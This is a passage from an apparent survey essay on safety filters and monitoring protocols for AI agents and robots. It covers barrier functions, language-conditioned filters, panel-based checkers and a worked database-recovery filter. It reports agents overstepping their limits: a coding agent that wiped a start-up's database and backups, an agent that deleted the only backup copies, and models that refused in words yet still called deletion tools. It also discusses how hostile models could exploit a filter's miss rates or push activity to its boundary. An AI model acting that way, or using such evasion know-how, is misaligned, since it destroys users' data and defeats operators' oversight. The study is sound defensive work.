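Control theorists call this a *barrier Lyapunov function*. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 0.69 at 0.2 and 2.4 at 0.11. The filter requires the penalty to fall whenever the clearance is below a target level *h_c*:

d*W*/d*t* ≤ −β ( *W*(*h*) − *W*(*h_c*) )

The constant β sets how quickly the clearance must recover. If β is 2 and the target is 0.3, a system with a clearance of 0.2 must reduce its penalty at a rate of at least 0.58 per unit of time. Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance then never drops below the lower of its starting value and the target. The proof requires that the starting state satisfy a condition on how fast the clearance is changing, and that the system stay in a region where the first token has enough influence over the last.

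One test of the filter used a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. "Toxicity" measures how far the second point has turned from a chosen safe direction, and failure begins at 60 degrees. In 150 trials, the median smallest clearance from failure was 0.080 with an earlier barrier filter, or about 55 degrees from the safe direction. With the new filter it was 0.340, or about 33 degrees. Neither filter let any trial reach failure, and the new filter's larger clearance took more control effort.

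Even so, two of the 150 trials (1.3%) broke the margin that the filter should maintain according to the proof. The proof assumes that the filter updates its action continuously, but the simulation updated it at intervals. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but have not yet confirmed it with shorter intervals. Borquez's simulated robot had a similar problem when its filter reacted only at control steps.

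No one has yet run this filter on a real language model. The analysis leaves out the random choice of tokens and the discrete layers of an actual network, and it allows corrections of any size. Singh and colleagues leave tests on even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to future work.

### Robots that take safety rules in words

All of these filters have a fixed failure set, so a new safety requirement usually means retraining. This is inconvenient for a household robot's owner, who may want it to avoid a vase one day and a hot pan the next. In August 2026, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai proposed a filter that takes the requirement as a sentence (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*).

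The state combines the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the written rule. A large model trained to control robots turns these into a list of 2,048 numbers. The failure set depends on the rule, so the same scene can be safe under one rule and unsafe under another. A critic scores the robot's proposed action and allows it if the score exceeds a small positive threshold, which leaves some room for errors in training.

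If the score is below the threshold, the filter draws several alternative actions. Some come from a policy trained to maximise safety, and others are small random changes to the proposed action. The filter then executes the closest alternative to the proposed action among those that pass the threshold. Tabbara and colleagues found that this worked better overall than taking the first action from the safety policy.

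Training one filter for each rule and combining their verdicts is a simpler design, but it can miss a danger even when each filter is right. Suppose a robot arm can avoid a cup only by hitting a plate, and can avoid the plate only by hitting the cup. Each filter classifies the state as safe because the arm can avoid the object that filter covers. A single filter that takes both rules can learn that no safe action remains.

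The researchers tested their filter in simulation on picking up and placing objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks. They report that it reduced violations of the stated rules and worked to some extent on rules of the same general kind that were not in its training. These results are encouraging for filters with flexible rules, but they do not show that a filter can enforce any instruction an owner might think of.

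Training the filter also requires converting each written rule into a failure margin. "Do not touch the vase" is easy to express as a distance, but "do not leave the container unstable" is not. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested how well eleven models that process both images and text could judge whether a rule had been broken. A judge answers yes or no, and training converts each answer into a fixed negative or positive number, so the critic loses the information about near misses that a distance would provide. The test data came from 5,000 simulated robot runs, 88.6% of which contained at least one violation. Violations should be rarer in ordinary use, so a judge's accuracy may be different there.

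### Hostile users and hostile policies

None of the four language-model studies tested a nominal policy that tried to defeat its filter. ReGuard's drivers were ordinary Llama models that drove badly, and Singh and colleagues used a nominal controller that did nothing. Karnik and Bansal did not study adversaries that adapt to the filter, which they leave for later work.

BarrierSteer comes closest because its adaptive attack took the defence into account. But the attacker was a user who wrote the prompts, and the model had no aims of its own. The results show how the filter handles manipulation from outside, which is an important problem for a public chatbot. They are much weaker evidence of how it would handle an untrusted model working against its operators, the case monitoring protocols are designed for. Baheri and Wei's scripted adversary was closer to that case, though its simulated world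 was very small.

ReGuard's missed detections matter more when the driver is hostile. An ordinary driver proposes unsafe actions by mistake and may make safer choices after some of the 44% that get through, but a hostile driver could keep proposing unsafe actions. If the misses were independent, two unsafe proposals would give it a 69% chance of getting at least one approved.

The filters also differ in who could install them. BRT-Align and BarrierSteer need access to the model's hidden states, so a company that uses a model through an API could not normally add them itself. ReGuard needs only the text describing the situation and the agent's proposed action, so it could in principle supervise a much larger model than those tested, which had at most eight billion parameters.

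Training ReGuard for a new task is harder. It learned to drive from many simulated car crashes, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many areas where agents work still lack reliable simulators. A company that wanted such a filter for its servers would need a copy of them where an agent could delete databases and leak fake passwords thousands of times, and a program that correctly recognised each failure.

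## What each tradition could adopt from the other

Bajcsy and Fisac, who proposed safety filters for chatbots, argue that control engineering and AI research each have strengths the other lacks. Control engineers can work out where a feedback loop will lead over many steps, but they build their models by hand and tend to treat people as crude worst-case obstacles. AI researchers have models that can represent almost any situation and imitate how people talk, but they have no mature method for analysing a long interaction between a system and its user.

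Bajcsy and Fisac propose separating *values* from *needs*. Values are what the system should pursue, such as a user's taste for short answers, and they enter the mathematics as an objective. Needs are conditions the system must never violate, such as keeping the user from financial ruin, and they enter as hard constraints. Bajcsy and Fisac think AI safety has concentrated on values. They add that a system must have a safe response to a dangerous input as well as detect it, and that a safety filter computes the two together.

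Bajcsy and Fisac then extend the safety filter theorem to conversations. The state is the AI's internal representation, and the theorem guarantees that the AI never enters a state in which it believes a need may have been violated. If the AI fails to recognise a harm, the theorem can hold while the user suffers it. They chose this version because a chatbot may be unable to tell that a remark has hurt someone. The weakness would matter more with an untrusted model, since their filter uses the same representation as the nominal policy. A monitoring protocol avoids this shared representation by using a separate model as the checker.

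### Harms without an agreed failure set

A filter also needs someone to define what counts as failure. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest three sources. Society can set explicit rules, individual users can report needs such as a severe allergy, and language models can supply common sense. They support the third with a few examples, which they call anecdotal, of GPT-4 recognising everyday hazards from text and pictures.

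*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, holds that the agents' possible failures are open-ended and cannot all be listed at design time. A longer list also would not settle disagreements about what counts as a failure. Two users may differ over whether a piece of investment advice was reckless or merely bold, but a filter has to draw a line somewhere and enforce it absolutely.

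This objection is decisive against a filter meant to prevent every harm, but much weaker against one that protects only a few things everyone agrees are worth protecting, such as the last copy of a database. Other harms would still require a monitoring model.

### People as part of the dynamics

To predict a conversation, the filter also needs limits on what the user might do next. Bajcsy and Fisac define a set of conceivable actions for each state of the user's mind, and the filter must keep the user safe whichever of them the user takes. Designers can include every possible action or exclude some, such as the user knowingly hurting themselves.

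If designers assume that any user might put metal in a microwave after any sentence, the chatbot can't safely say anything, but if they assume that adults never will, the guarantee fails with the first adult who does. Bajcsy and Fisac propose using language models to simulate a wide range of users, including hostile ones, and expect the assurances to improve as the models do. But a thousand simulated users may not include the one whose actions would cause harm. Bajcsy and Fisac concede that learned models will probably allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare events with severe consequences. They also warn that someone could use a system that predicts people well to manipulate them.

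People are therefore a poor place to start. Engineers can mostly write down how a database or a spending account responds to commands, so the ideas below are more likely to work there.

### A second reason to stop an action

Monitoring protocols stop actions that look suspicious. They could also stop actions that make failure unavoidable, since these can look entirely innocent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free space on a full backup disk. It finds a folder named "active", takes this to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents. The folder held the only copies from which operators could restore the database. The agent meant no harm, had permission to delete files, and was doing its task. A check on what would remain after the deletion would have shown that the database could not be recovered.

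A simple version of this check sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's record of its task, which operators can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which they can restore only in part. It then classifies actions by their effect on the world, such as those that change nothing and those that another action can exactly undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also proposes reversibility classes for agents' actions.

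Such classes are only a rough guide to danger. In another of He and Yu's examples, an agent tries to fix a connection fault by opening a database to the whole internet. One command closes it again, so the change is reversible, but anyone who copied the data in the meantime still has it. Emailing a receipt to the right customer is irreversible but harmless. An action is dangerous if it makes failure unavoidable, which depends on the state as well as the action.

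Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a check of this kind, though without a language model. Their simulated car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. They inserted faults into its high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. A faulty command could make the mission impossible even if the car still drove safely. Their monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected a command if the car would become unsafe or the mission could no longer succeed.

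| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% |
| Driving and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% |

Each figure comes from 108 runs. The third monitor detected many faults but usually too late to save the mission. The success rate was 52% when looking one step ahead, 72% with four steps, and 73% with eight. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, the look-ahead monitor raised the success rate of a learned driving policy from 28% to 75%.

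Most of what a software agent does is hard to model, unlike a mission with checkpoints and a fuel gauge. A recoverability check built on a bad model would add false alarms and catch little. Operators could limit the check to things they can model, such as backups, permissions and spending, and rely on the suspicion score for everything else. An action that passes the check should still face the same suspicion threshold, because the check covers only the failures in its model.

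### Testing the fallback first

In April 2026 a coding agent wiped the live database of PocketOS, a start-up. According to the founder's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent did this with a single call to the cloud provider, which asked for no confirmation. The call also deleted the backups, because they were on the same storage volume. Tom's Hardware later reported that the provider had recovered the data, apparently in full, and had extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

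PocketOS had a fallback, but it was no longer available when PocketOS needed it. A simulation-based safety filter would have tested the deletion followed by a restore, and the restore would have failed. A delayed deletion passes the same test because the provider can still cancel it for 48 hours.

Monitoring protocols could require this test before any action that might need undoing. Some agent systems already provide recovery procedures, but these still need to be tested. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. A language model writes the compensating actions, so they can contain the same kind of mistake as the original steps. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and environment to an earlier checkpoint, but keeps information from the failed attempt to help the agent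 avoid repeating the error. It can restore only what the checkpoint saved.

Tsai and Hariri's monitor doesn't run this test. It simulates the proposed command but not the fallback that would replace it. In all 30 failed runs they analysed, the fallback took over but wasn't enough. Traffic was dense in 21 of them. They conclude that their system needs stronger recovery more than better detection. A filter that also simulated the fallback might have intervened earlier, while lane-keeping and slowing down could still save the car.

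However, a full trial restore of a large database can take hours, and the live database will have changed by the time it finishes. Operators would have to test recovery over a range of states in advance and then quickly check that the current state is within that range, as Jäger and colleagues did for their wheeled robot. Nobody will have done this testing for a one-off action on an unfamiliar system, so the protocol would have to ask a person instead.

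### Stating the operating domain

A safety filter's proof applies only within a stated operating domain. Trial results for a monitoring protocol could also be limited to a stated domain, defined by the untrusted model, the monitoring model, the tools, the kinds of task and the number of reviewers in the trials. The agent would lose some of its permissions outside those conditions.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed model for such a statement. It is a framework for judging the advice that language models give to the operators of industrial plants. Misra and colleagues designed it because a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad action. For example, a model may work out that a reactor has lost cooling and then recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow meter.

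The framework turns each recommendation into a structured record and checks it against a written profile of the plant. The record must pass five tests:

1. It is complete and fits the profile.
2. Its evidence is valid and matches the state of the plant.
3. It shows enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
4. The plant's procedures and the model's authority allow the action.
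5. The predicted physical consequences stay acceptable for a period that the model cannot shorten.

A recommendation that fails any test gets no overall score, so a good explanation cannot make up for a dangerous action. Waiting, verifying and passing the matter to a person count as legitimate recommendations. The framework limits the model's authority to one of three levels: giving advice, proposing actions for approval, or proposing actions within set limits. The level can fall when the evidence gets worse, but the model cannot raise it by claiming an emergency.

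Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model. They wrote both existing profiles themselves, one for a chemical reactor and one for a distillation column, and an error in a profile would produce wrong verdicts. They plan a harder test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant. The framework evaluates advice offline and controls nothing, so it is more like an exam than a safety filter.

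A reactor's gauges show when it is leaving its operating domain, but nothing comparable shows whether a new programming task resembles those in a trial. A hostile model might choose tasks that only appear to resemble them. The domain also goes out of date as models change. He and Yu note that providers change models without notice, which can invalidate earlier measurements of a checker's accuracy. Wan and colleagues note that the model being checked may also change too often for anyone to recertify the whole system each time. Stating the domain would at least show which trials to repeat after an update.

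### Testing filters against a policy that seeks failure

Designers of learned filters could also borrow from AI monitoring protocols the assumption that the nominal policy may be trying to cause harm. They would train a second policy to cause failures with the filter in place, let it make many attempts, and report how often it succeeded. The studies of ReGuard and the other language-model filters did not include such a test.

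Existing tests are incomplete. Tsai and Hariri placed faults near checkpoints and restricted areas, where they would do the most damage, but the faults did not adapt to the monitor. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, propose a supervision layer modelled on the Simplex architecture. In one of their four tasks, a user asks for the deletion of a patient's record "just for fun". Four of seven older models refused in words but used their tools anyway. When the researchers replayed the recorded failures, the layer flagged every unsafe call in time. However, recorded failures cannot change in response to the checks, and the researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not cover attempts to evade detection.

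Passing an adversarial test is limited evidence. If 300 independent attempts by one attacker all fail, that attacker's success rate is probably below 1%, but a better attacker might succeed every time. A filter redesigned to resist the attacker may also block more harmless actions. The designers of a lane-keeping aid for ordinary drivers could reasonably decide against that redesign. They would still learn from the test how much the filter's record depends on drivers not looking for its mistakes.

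### Evidence that the nominal policy can influence

Filters usually treat sensor errors as noise within fixed limits. But a policy that chooses a car's route also determines whether the camera faces the low sun, so it can make large errors more common. Monitoring protocols have to account for this kind of influence because the untrusted model writes much of what the checker reads. Misra and colleagues recommend trusting evidence according to its source, so that a reading straight from the plant counts for more than a model's claim about the reading.

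He and Yu build this into a system for checking changes to cloud infrastructure. An agent submits each proposed change with a signed record of what it has read, which tools it has used and why it wants the change. The agent compiles that record and could leave things out, so the checkers also receive a description of the current system that a trusted component has collected.

The checkers are a panel of two, four or seven language models with different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. A change goes ahead only if the weighted approvals reach a threshold and no critical reviewer objects with high confidence. The agent and the checkers cannot make the change themselves. A separate gate makes it after verifying the votes.

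The size of the panel depends on a consequence score *R* between 0 and 1:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − *ηU*), where *R*₀ = max { *BP*, *γI*, *λD* }

Here *B* is the share of the infrastructure affected, *P* the level of privilege, *I* the irreversibility of the change and *D* the sensitivity of the data. *U* measures how incomplete or out of date the evidence is, and the Greek letters are constants that the operators choose. Suppose the largest of the three terms is 0.6, *U* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.4. Then *R* is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, compared with 0.6 if the evidence were complete. An agent that leaves out evidence should therefore get more scrutiny, provided the system notices the gap.

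This score already combines the two reasons for stopping an action, since irreversibility affects how closely the panel reviews it. But He and Yu give any raw file deletion the highest irreversibility rating, whether or not other copies exist. A recoverability check would distinguish deleting the only remaining copy from deleting one of several.

They tested the system on synthetic scenarios, with 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes in the final test, and ran each one five times:

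| Checker | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using copies of one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials. An agent's review of its own work is a weak baseline. The mixed panel also included stronger models than the panel of copies, so variety may not explain the whole gap between the two panels. When He and Yu removed only the requirement for diversity, the mixed panel approved 6.9% of the unsafe changes. In a simulation where the checkers always made the same errors, the figure was 8.4%. The median check took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

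He and Yu wrote and labelled the scenarios themselves, and they say the system makes safety more probable but does not guarantee it. The unsafe changes were also fixed in advance, so the low approval rate may not hold for an agent that learns what the panel accepts.

Designers can take distrust of evidence too far. If the nominal policy could control everything the filter observes, the partial-observation bound implies that the filter could avoid danger only by also refusing harmless actions. Distrust is useful only if the filter has some source of evidence that the policy can't control, such as a separate radar or the storage provider's own log.

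### Human attention as a limited resource

Baheri and Wei's filter can always hand control to a person, but in practice that person may be busy. If a filter hands over 20 cases an hour and each takes five minutes to review, a single reviewer's queue keeps growing. Designers could limit the number of handovers, as monitoring protocols do for flagged actions.

Better prediction can help a filter stay within that limit. Tsai and Hariri's monitor used its fallback about 17 times per run when it predicted one step ahead and about five times when it predicted four steps ahead. No person was involved in these runs, but if a person had been needed for each intervention, the longer prediction would have avoided most of that work.

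A filter that passed more actions whenever its reviewers were busy would lose its guarantee. Limited attention should therefore affect only how long an action waits, even though this slows work on busy days. Misra and colleagues also warn that technical tests only partly capture alarm fatigue, so studies of real operators would be needed to determine the right number of handovers.

### A database with a 15-minute limit

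A company could combine these ideas to protect the live database its customers use. Suppose an agent edits it, and the company can tolerate an outage of at most 15 minutes. If an edit goes wrong, operators return the database to its latest snapshot, a saved copy, by restoring everything that has changed since, at 10 GB a minute.

The filter tracks *s*, the number of gigabytes changed since the last verified snapshot. Restoring takes *s*/10 minutes, so the database stays recoverable within the limit as long as *s* is at most 150. An edit of *e* gigabytes passes if

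*s* + *e* ≤ 150

Suppose *s* is 140 and the agent proposes a 20 GB edit. A restore after this edit would take 16 minutes, so the filter holds the edit. Waiting is safe because a restore from the present state takes only 14 minutes. While the edit waits, the system makes a new snapshot, restores it on a spare machine and checks the result. If the copy is good, *s* falls to zero, the edit goes ahead, and *s* becomes 20. Splitting the edit into two 10 GB edits wouldn't get around the limit, because the first would pass but the second would have to wait.

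The filter depends on several precautions:

- The snapshots are stored where the agent's credentials do not work, which PocketOS's backups were not.
- The storage service measures *s*, and the database cancels any edit that grows beyond its declared size.
- The restore starts automatically. He and Yu assume that a human review typically takes 12 minutes, a figure they chose without measuring it. If a person had to approve the restore, only three minutes would be left for it, and the limit would fall to 30 GB.

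The filter should also account for customers' changes to the database. If customers write 0.5 GB a minute and a new snapshot takes 20 minutes to make and verify, they add 10 GB while the agent waits. The filter then has to stop the agent's edits and start a snapshot at 140 GB.

A filter that counts only gigabytes would miss many harms. If the agent copies the customer list to an outside address, *s* doesn't change. The monitoring model therefore reads every query and edit, and blocks any that would send data out of the company. It also looks for small, damaging edits. An edit that swaps customers' addresses might change only 1 GB, and the next snapshot would include the error. If someone noticed a week later, after 700 GB of changes, restoring the last good snapshot would take 70 minutes.

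| Proposed action | Time to restore afterwards | Monitoring model | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB edit when *s* is 40 | 6 minutes | No concern | The edit runs |
| The same edit, with odd changes to addresses | 6 minutes | Flags possible damage | The edit runs, but no later snapshot counts as verified until a person has reviewed it |
| 20 GB edit when *s* is 140 | 16 minutes | No concern | The edit waits for a verified snapshot |
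| Sending the customer list outside | Unchanged | Flags a leak | The system blocks the action |

The second response saves human attention without relying on it for safety. The agent can keep working while the edit waits for review, because the company can still undo the damage. If the reviewer is slow, *s* keeps rising until the filter stops the agent. But swapped addresses could send parcels to the wrong homes before anyone restores the database, so this response suits only edits whose effects stay inside the database for a while.

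The 15-minute limit also doesn't account for lost work. Returning to a snapshot removes customers' orders along with the agent's mistakes. The company would need to log the orders separately and allow time to re-enter them, which would lower the limit further.

### Waiting until the last recoverable moment

The limit of 150 GB depends on the restore rate, and 10 GB a minute may be only an average. Suppose the rate varies from one restore to the next in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 GB a minute. The table shows how often a restore would take too long if *s* had reached the limit:

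| Limit on *s* | Restore rate needed | Chance that the restore takes too long |
|---|---|---|
| 150 GB | 10 GB a minute | 50% |
| 135 GB | 9 GB a minute | 16% |
| 120 GB | 8 GB a minute | 2.3% |
| 105 GB | 7 GB a minute | 0.1% |

If it used the average rate, the filter would fail in half of the cases where it was most needed. A least-restrictive filter is especially vulnerable to this error because it lets the nominal policy act freely right up to the boundary. An ordinary agent might seldom reach the boundary, but a hostile one could bring *s* to 150 GB and then cause damage.

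The least-restrictive rule does not require a rough estimate, though this is a strong argument against applying the rule to one. Control engineers would use the slowest plausible rate, as the braking car's filter can assume poor grip. At 7 GB a minute, the limit is 105 GB and the agent waits for snapshots more often. Even 105 GB could be too high, because the bell curve may also understate rare problems, such as a storage network that fails during the same incident as the database.

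A suspicion score gives some protection here because it does not depend on the restore rate. If the monitoring model flags several strange edits when *s* is only 60, operators can stop the agent while they still have plenty of time. The trial restores also help, because each one that verifies a snapshot also measures the rate. After a few months, the company could set the limit from dozens of measurements.
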